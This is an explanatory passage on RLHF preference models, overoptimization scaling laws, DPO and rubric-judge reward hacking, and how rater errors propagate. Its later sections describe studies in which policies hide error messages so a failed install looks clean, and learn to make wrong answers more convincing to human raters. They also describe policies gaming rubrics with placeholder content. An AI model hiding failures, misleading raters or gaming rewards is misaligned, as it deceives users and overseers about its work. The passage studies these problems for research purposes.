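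### Comparison data from other models

Response shift can be much larger when a team trains its preference model on other models' responses. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained a preference model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and various Llama and Mistral models. They then asked people to compare pairs of responses from the language model they wanted to train. The preference model agreed with those people only 56% of the time.

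Their breakdown by length suggests what went wrong. Averaged over their ten types of task, accuracy was as follows:

| Test pairs | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| From the original collection | 80% | 67% |
| From the model they wanted to train | 66% | 46% |

On the new pairs, the preference model did worse than chance when the shorter response was better, and for summaries it was right only 34% of the time. Kutalev and Markoff conclude that it had learned little that was useful on these responses except to favor longer ones, even though they had balanced the training pairs so that longer responses didn't win more often. The prompts in the two sets may also have differed, so the responses may not explain the whole loss. Still, the result is a warning for teams that plan to use public comparison data or an off-the-shelf preference model, because accuracy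 on the original collection gave little sign of the problem.

People can also write responses unlike any in the data. Anthropic's researchers tested their 2022 preference models on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. In the worse one, it claims to have done the search and gives a polished explanation of the Electoral College with the wrong number of electors. The preference models scored the worse response far higher.

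The researchers thought the error might be so large because they had written that response themselves, while the training data contained only responses from models. Another possible cause is that crowdworkers rewarded confident answers without checking them. The largest model was confidently wrong on two other comparisons in the set, both of which also paired an admission of ignorance with a sophisticated but misleading answer. Its accuracy on the whole set was still 86%, compared with a reported human average of 75%.

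Accuracy can fall even further when the standard for a good answer changes. When Anthropic's researchers trained preference models only on helpfulness comparisons, the models scored far below chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. The test prompts and responses were unfamiliar, but the models had also learned a standard that conflicted with the one used in the test.

### The same content in different words

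A preference model should rank two responses the same way if someone rewords both without changing their meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making 28 kinds of changes to the pairs in *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of preference models on chat, reasoning and safety. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Most changes affected both the prompt and the responses, so the results combine the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses.

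All ten leading preference models lost accuracy when Wu and colleagues changed the original test, and some fell below chance on the harsher changes. The clearest case is in mathematics, where the original test puts every correct answer in a box and every incorrect one after the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to use the format as a clue to correctness, which the original test could not reveal because the clue always worked there.

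Wu and colleagues also trained their own preference model in the standard way. Across all the changes, its accuracy fell from 94% to 78% on ordinary chat and from 87% to 66% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points on both chat and reasoning, and by 12 points on safety. The conventional scoring model with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

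Adding a training penalty for the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's score cut the average accuracy loss on chat from 15 points to 8. The penalty also helped with changes that the training hadn't included. In best-of-64 and related tests, the new model led to better responses than the standard one, winning up to 59% of comparisons. However, accuracy on the original wording fell by 3 points on chat and 6 on safety.

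### Other languages and long inputs

Newer preference models also lose accuracy in other languages. *mR3* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual preference models, says that existing ones still do worse outside English. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tested an implicit preference model trained in English and measured accuracies of 71% in English, 69% in French, 67% in German, 62% in Russian and 61% in Spanish. It also found that scores were unreliable when responses were first translated into English, and suggests that translation may distort the text. This is a reason for some caution about the losses that LeVine and colleagues measured on translated summaries.

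M-RewardBench, a translation of *RewardBench* into 23 languages, is the broadest of these tests. According to *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, two newer models do better on it than the models originally tested. This indicates progress in other languages, but the gap with English could be unchanged if the newer models also improved in English.

There is less evidence about long inputs. Anthropic's 2022 preference models were slightly more accurate on the first turn of a conversation than on later turns, and accuracy hardly changed after that. But the test conversations came from the same collection as the training data, so they are weak evidence of how accurately a preference model trained on short chats would score an answer about a 200-page contract.

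### Preference models that reason before scoring

Wu and colleagues tested three generative preference models that only named the better response. Rewording affected them about as much as it affected conventional scoring models.

Reasoning before the verdict may help more. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests preference models on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese creative writing. The responses in each pair are grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length, so a model can't rely on those cues. Conventional models got 52.7% right, barely better than chance, and ordinary language models asked to act as judges got 53.9%. The study reports 30% higher accuracy for generative preference models than for conventional ones, and attributes this to their intermediate reasoning. The ability to write text can't be enough by itself, since the untrained judges also have it and did poorly.

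But the accuracy of both kinds of preference model varied greatly from one genre to another. A team that checked a reasoning model on one kind of story would therefore learn little about its accuracy on another. In NVIDIA's work on Nemotron 3 Ultra, serious failures also remained despite reasoning.

### Different base models on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder general test of preference models, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts, the model must pick the one good response out of four. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the best averaged 84%.

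Much of that drop may come from the format. If a model ranks the good response above any single bad one 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will rank it above all three only 73% of the time. The differences between types of task are more informative about coverage. Malik and colleagues trained the same base model on two sets of comparisons. It scored 74% on factual accuracy and 71% on telling relevant answers from irrelevant ones after training on the first set, and 63% and 94% after training on the second. Each model's strengths depended on its data much more than the overall averages of 64% and 67% suggest.

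Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model used as a judge, scored higher than the top preference model on mathematics (90% vs. 78%) but lower on relevance (81% vs. 98%).

Malik and colleagues used 17 of their preference models for reinforcement learning, always starting from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Some of the preference models were built on Tulu models and others on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both families descend from the same pretrained model, but different developers fine-tuned them.

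| Preference models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, with Tulu comparisons | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 built on Tulu, with other comparisons only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The other three were deliberately poor models, which produced policies between 38.0 and 56.4.) The Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting among 16 responses from the starting policy. Yet they improved the policy by at most about 2 points, while even the weakest Tulu-based model in the first row improved it by about 6. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

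Response shift could explain this pattern. The Llama-based models ranked the starting policy's responses well, so their problems may have begun when training changed those responses. One of the three had learned from the same Tulu comparisons as most models in the first row, so the labeled data can't explain its result. The cause must be how the two networks generalize from those comparisons, or something else, such as the spread of their scores, which can also affect reinforcement learning. With only three Llama-based models, it is hard to tell which.

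Malik and colleagues describe the second row as a mismatch between the prompts used to train the preference model and those used in reinforcement learning. But the Tulu comparisons also include responses from the starting policy, so the responses may matter as much as the prompts. In their separate test on 977 prompts, preference models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher than other preference models did.

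### What a fixed test misses

All of these tests use a fixed collection of responses, so a new policy can produce responses that none of them contains. The choice of responses also affects the score. When Malik and colleagues built their test of factual accuracy, preference models detected errors more easily when another model had been told to make them than when they arose naturally. Developers can also tune their models to a popular test until it stops being informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated with worse results after RLHF.

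Average accuracy also gives every pair the same weight. A model that scores the wrong response 0.1 points higher and one that scores it 5 points higher are each marked wrong on one pair, although the second error could dominate training. If a flaw affects only one prompt in 10,000, a test the size of RewardBench 2 has a 17% chance of including any examples of it.

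## How far can a policy be optimized before its quality falls?

To see what fixed tests miss, researchers train policies against a preference model and measure the policies' quality during training. Quality usually rises at first and later falls, while the preference model's score keeps climbing. Researchers call this decline in quality overoptimization. The KL divergence at which it begins depends on the optimization method, the preference model and the comparison data. The training score doesn't show where quality peaks, so a team has to measure quality in some other way.

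### Early demonstrations in games and summaries

The problem is easy to see in Atari games because the game's own score measures true performance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a result by Ibarz and colleagues, who took a fully trained preference model, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent from scratch to maximize the model's score. The agent's score under the frozen model kept rising while its score in the game plummeted. The frozen model was the best from several training runs, so the failure wasn't just the result of an unlucky run. Leike and colleagues point out that once feedback stops, no new label can correct a loophole the agent has found.

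Summaries have no built-in score, so Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. With moderate optimization, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those written by the original Reddit posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training. Stiennon and colleagues then optimized policies to different strengths against the same preference model. As optimization increased, labelers judged the summaries to be better at first and then worse, and the preference model's scores eventually became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

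### Simulating the labelers with a gold model

Tracing this curve in detail requires estimating quality accurately at many points, which would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore simulated the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter preference model, the gold model, and treated its score as the true quality. They sampled pairs of responses from the starting policy and marked the one with the higher gold score as better. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

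In such experiments the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this difference in size imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy chose among a growing number of samples:

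| Samples (n) | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score rises at every step, even though the correct answer appears at n = 10 and is gone by n = 100. Gold scores for a single prompt are erratic and form a smooth pattern only when averaged over many prompts.

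Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and found that the average gold score $R$ fits

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and have to be estimated from data. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $b$ how soon the rise turns into a fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve:

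| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples, so best-of-n becomes impractical long before that point. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

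Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold for very small changes to the policy.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy preference models allow more optimization before quality falls. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every proxy size, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. Because $b$ is in the exponent, a small reduction has a large effect. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

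More comparisons helped too, although the effect on the constants was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, whereas 8,000 different comparisons did. (Other experiments at OpenAI contradicted the finding that larger proxies need about as many comparisons to get started, so it may be specific to this setup.)

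Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. Their finding doesn't conflict with the worst cases described earlier, in which a model with low test error has a disastrous flaw, because their proxies all came from one model family and learned from one source of comparisons. Their test set also contained responses from the policy they went on to optimize, an advantage that a team with an off-the-shelf preference model doesn't have.

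A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. However, NVIDIA more recently observed that capable policies increasingly exploit preference models. Two policy sizes from 2022 aren't enough to establish whether larger policies exploit the proxy more, and Gao and colleagues warn that their trends may not hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

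A KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its quality began to fall at a much higher divergence. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. The two methods look more alike in a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

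### Why selecting for noise isn't enough to make quality fall

The simplest explanation of the gap between proxy and gold scores is that the proxy score contains noise. Let $X$ be a response's true score and $Z$ an independent error, so that the proxy score is $X + Z$. A response with a high proxy score is probably good, but its error is probably also positive. If both quantities are normally distributed, the expected true score of a response with proxy score $c$ is

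$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose both averages are 0, the true scores have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.5. The fraction of the variance in proxy scores that comes from true scores is then 1/1.5, so a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true score of 2 and an expected error of 1.

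This explains why true quality falls short of the proxy score, but not why it declines. The fraction is positive whatever the variances are, so a higher proxy score always implies a higher expected true score. In the example, each further point of proxy score adds two-thirds of a point of expected true quality, however far optimization goes. Gao and colleagues conclude that the declines in their experiments must come from noise with a different distribution or from some other failure of the proxy.

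A change in the distribution of the preference model's errors can be enough to make quality fall. Suppose the model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses perfectly, and its error on the remaining one has a standard deviation of 10. The errors are still unrelated to quality, but their distribution now has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution with the same overall standard deviation.

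| Proxy score | Expected true score with normal noise | Expected true score with rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.97 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.06 |

The second preference model is the better guide up to a score of about 4. Above that, responses that deserve such scores are so rare that nearly every one the model gives is due to an error. This flaw would barely affect its results on a test set, and moderate optimization would not reveal it.

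Errors unrelated to quality can undo the gain from optimization, but they can't make the policy worse on average than it was at the start. Among responses with equal errors, better ones still get higher proxy scores, so best-of-n still slightly favors good responses. The policy can end up worse than it started only if the preference model overrates responses that are worse than average.

Extrapolation can produce such errors. Gao and colleagues give the example of a preference model that learned from its data to favor longer answers. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps, and a long enough answer is worse than the one it started with. In other experiments, they saw policies give very long answers to questions that called for short ones. They expect extrapolation to be the main reason for the falls in quality they measured, but the experiments don't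 separate it from heavy-tailed error, and both probably contribute.

### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but had no formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a September 2026 study from MIT, propose one. Let $K$ be the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference policy that a team allows, and $M$ the number of comparisons. In their model, the average improvement $\Delta$ in true score can be no larger than

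$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of true scores, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt.

The KL budget limits how selective the policy can be. A budget of $K$ nats allows a selection of roughly one in $e^K$, and picking the best of $m$ random responses gains about $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ when $m$ is large. The comparison data also limit selection, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. Under the model's assumption that the data contain no information about any other response, even a perfect learner can do no better than choosing the best of those $2pM$.

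If p = 0.01, 300,000 comparisons set a data limit of log 6,001, or about 8.7 nats, which allows a gain of up to 4.17 standard deviations. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit to 9.4 nats but increases the possible gain by only 4%, to 4.33 standard deviations. A team with a KL budget of 5 nats gets no benefit from the extra data in this model, because its budget is already the smaller of the two limits. To make full use of 12 nats, a team would need about 8 million comparisons. These figures are illustrations, since p is a stylized quantity that no one has measured for a real preference model.

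Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any number of samples, and then checked which function of M best described these peaks. For the smallest proxy, the results were as follows:

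| Function of the number of comparisons | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is good, but the evidence for the square root is weaker because $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ are almost linear functions of each other over this range. The predicted form fitted significantly better than $\log M$ for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted slightly better when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The pattern was similar when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the samples that approximates the exact solution to the RLHF objective.

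They varied M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered only 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, so the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. A team that collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see less benefit.

The theory is also much simpler than real training. It assumes that true scores are independent and normally distributed, that people choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality, and that a label gives no information about responses that no one compared. But in the experiment, every response came from a new prompt, so the proxies could do well only by generalizing. The close fit suggests the formula is a good summary but doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. Aouad and colleagues also checked the scores for four prompts and found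 they weren't normally distributed.

The theorem limits how much quality can improve but doesn't establish when it will fall. A policy that exceeds the data limit could in principle stop improving without getting worse. Whether it gets worse depends on how the preference model scores responses poorly covered by its training data. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

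### DPO and similar methods

DPO has no separate preference model to exploit, but quality still follows the same curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO pushes the score difference in each pair toward a fixed target, while SLiC stops pushing once the difference is large enough. They tried each method at seven strengths of the KL constraint.

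With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When the constraint was weak, most policies peaked after only a quarter of the comparisons and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model declined less, and when trained with IPO it showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fits about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

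A team can't rely on the usual training statistics to find where a policy's quality peaks. For models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the implicit preference model's accuracy at ranking pairs and the quality of the policy's summaries. Quality still declined when they penalized length, so the policies must have been exploiting more than a bias toward long answers.

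Rafailov and colleagues argue that the problem arises because many policies fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three responses, and the data contain two labels, one preferring the first to the second and one preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is then lowest when the first two responses have equal scores. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that nearly always gives the third response, which no one has judged, and splits the remaining probability equally between the first two. In a small simulated task with a single labeled pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

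### Rubrics and AI judges

Policies can also overoptimize a rubric score from an AI judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a different set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, and the stronger model's grade served as the gold score.

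Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues trained on science questions instead, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. During the decline, the reward on the training prompts averaged 98% for medicine and 95% for science, so a team watching only that number would have thought training was going very well.

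The size of the gap between the judges' scores means little, because one judge may be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The stronger judge could still have errors that change as the policy changes, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. On science questions, every late answer reached the length limit.

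Their remedy is to leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that no single criterion is always rewarded. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping groups of similar criteria together added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. The peaks hardly changed, so dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

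### What a simulated judge leaves out

Researchers can measure quality thousands of times with a gold model, but they treat its labels as correct. In real RLHF, people may choose a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues name this difference as the main limitation of their work. A policy can overoptimize by exploiting either the preference model's errors in predicting people's choices or people's own errors of judgment. Experiments with a gold model can measure only the effects of the first kind of error, so a policy that gets better at sounding right could look like a success.

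The gold model is also a preference model with limited coverage, so it has to extrapolate when optimization produces unfamiliar responses, which are the ones where the measurement matters most. In the riddle above, it scored "a pothole" higher than "a sponge". Gold and proxy models may also share errors, particularly if they come from the same model family, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. An error that both models make can't show up as a gap between their scores, so quality may fall earlier or further than the experiments show.

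Simulated labels are also more consistent than human ones. The gold model always marked the higher-scoring response as better. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, carefully trained labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Noisier labels should make a preference model worse for the same number of comparisons, so quality may peak later with a gold model than it would with human labelers.

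The human judgments of summaries are therefore important evidence that the rise and fall isn't an artifact of simulation. But they come from one task and models that are several years old, and they are weak evidence of where the peak lies for a current chat model. To estimate the peak from the formulas, a team would have to fit $a$ and $b$ to its own policy, using judgments from humans, or at least from an independent judge, at several points during training.

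## How does an error at one stage pass into the next?

Each stage of RLHF learns from an earlier stage's output, so it usually inherits that stage's errors and adds some of its own. An error persists until someone compares the result with information that the earlier stages didn't use. For example, new labels can reveal that a preference model extrapolates badly from good labels, but not that the labelers keep making the same mistake.

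| Handoff | What the next stage inherits | What it can add | What could still correct the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations to sampled responses | The style and omissions of the demonstrations | Sampling settings that favor common answers | Responses from people or other models |
| Sampled responses to comparisons | Gaps in what the model wrote | Labelers' mistakes, or instructions that ask the wrong question | Expert checks, better instructions |
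| Comparisons to preference model | Both the gaps and the mistakes | Extrapolation to unfamiliar responses | Fresh labels on those responses |
| Preference model to policy | Scoring errors | A concentration on overrated responses | Independent tests of the policy |
| Policy to later training data | Habits that training rewarded | Spread to tasks where no one rewarded them | Filtering, or data from other sources |

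### From demonstrations to comparisons

Demonstrations affect which kinds of answers the fine-tuned model gives often enough for labelers to compare. Suppose every demonstrated medical answer ends with advice to see a doctor, and the model omits this advice from one answer in a thousand. Then 500 pairs of medical answers would contain about one answer without it. Labelers might prefer answers that omit the advice when it's unnecessary, but they would almost never see one, so the preference model would learn almost nothing about such answers. Developers can widen the range of answers by sampling from several models, as Bai and colleagues did when they had crowdworkers compare several versions of the policy at once.

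The labelers' choices also affect which prompts appear later. In Anthropic's interface, the chosen response became part of the conversation, and so part of the prompt for the next pair of responses. The researchers also discarded any comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. This removes some noise, but also evidence that two kinds of answer are about equally good.

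### Telling wrong labels from bad extrapolation

A preference model can overrate a response because the labelers would overrate it too, or because it predicts the labelers' choices badly. Let $q$ be the response's true quality, $h$ the score implied by the labelers' choices, and $r$ the preference model's score, with all three measured relative to the same alternative response. Then

$$r - q = \underbrace{(r - h)}_{\text{prediction error}} + \underbrace{(h - q)}_{\text{label error}}$$

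Prediction error is usually small on familiar responses. On responses unlike any in the comparison data, it consists largely of extrapolation error.

Fresh labels from the same raters measure $h$ on the new responses, so they reveal the prediction error but not the label error. Suppose a preference model predicts that raters will choose a new policy's answer over the old policy's 90% of the time, but raters choose it 70% of the time and experts who check the facts choose it 40% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to score differences of 2.2, 0.85 and −0.4. The preference model therefore overrates the new answer by 2.6 points, of which about 1.35 are prediction error and 1.25 are label error. More labels from the same raters could remove the prediction error, but the preference model would still favor the new answer even though it is worse than the old one.

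The test works only if the raters and the preference model evaluate the same text. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy, and the workers' choices showed far less improvement than the preference model's scores had predicted. But those scores were for single responses added to conversations that other models had written, whereas the workers held whole conversations with the policies under test. When the researchers used the preference model to score the workers' conversations instead, much of the discrepancy disappeared. A team that looked only at the original gap would therefore have overestimated the preference model's error on the policy's responses, because part of the gap came from the difference between the conversations.

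The labels in the same project clearly contained errors. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Some of this disagreement was presumably random, and a preference model can average out random mistakes. On a sample of about 320 pairs, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

Averaging labels across workers doesn't remove mistakes that many of them share. Although the instructions said that lying isn't helpful, workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A preference model that learned this habit would predict the workers' choices correctly. Fresh labels from the same workers would agree with its scores, so someone would have to click the links to find the error.

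### Raters who see only part of the work

Some label errors arise because raters can't see what a model did. A software assistant may run dozens of commands and leave only a short log for the user to judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns from such judgments. In its model, a rater sees a log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and values the log at the average value of those possible events. With unlimited comparisons, the preference model learns these averages exactly, up to a constant, so it has no prediction error and any remaining error comes from the labels.

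In their example, an assistant tries to install software and can discard the error messages if the installation fails. Suppose a failure with a visible error message is worth −5, a failure with a hidden message is worth −6 because the user will waste time finding the problem, and not trying is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, the rater values the empty log at −0.6 and labels it as better than the honest error message 99% of the time, even though a hidden failure is worse than a visible one. The rater would favor the honest log only if they thought more than five in six empty logs concealed a failure.

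Lang and colleagues prove that optimizing apparent value leads to at least one of two problems. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{seen}}$ its average value according to the raters. Let $O$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate what the policy did, counting zero when they don't, and $U$ the corresponding average underestimate. By definition,

$$J_{\text{seen}} - J = O - U$$

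Compare the policy that is truly best with a different one that looks best. The second has a higher $J_{\text{seen}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $O - U$ must be larger. Either the overestimate has risen, the underestimate has fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, a term that describes the effect on raters and doesn't require the policy to have any intention. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up true value to make its good work more visible. For example, an assistant might print a long log that the user would rather not read, just to prove that an installation succeeded. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

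Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. In four small simulations where the researchers knew the rater's beliefs exactly, standard RLHF never found the best policy, but a version that accounted for those beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one success to luck. That success and the one failure both involved the assistant that could hide errors. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine separate values for those two outcomes.

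No one knows real raters' beliefs this precisely, so the correction is hard to apply outside a simulation. Giving some raters the full record may be more practical, even if their labels cost more. Those labels would provide information that more judgments of the short log can't.

### Raters who judge more convincing answers

Raters can also make mistakes when they have all the information but little time. Their accuracy, like a preference model's, is known only for the kinds of responses on which someone checked it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether raters remain accurate as a policy changes.

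Wen and colleagues recruited 45 raters and sampled 250 questions for each of two tasks. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, the policy wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
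|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, preference model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preference model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setting while correctness barely improved. The last column includes only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there means its wrong answers became more convincing. In the first setting, the raters ended up doing worse than random guessing. Lower effort can't easily explain the results, since raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

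Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Those policies gave more correct answers, and raters mistook their wrong answers for correct ones far less often. The researchers conclude that training on imperfect rewards had led the other policies to exploit human weaknesses.

But the rewards in the reading task were worse than one would expect in ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 before giving them to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, over 85% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The preference models saw no passage at all, so they couldn't tell which answers were correct and could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded.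 The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full passages either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general preference model, using full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as it had in their rerun of the original setup. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't improve, but probably not everything about the original result. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific preference model. They accept that optimizing for human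 approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

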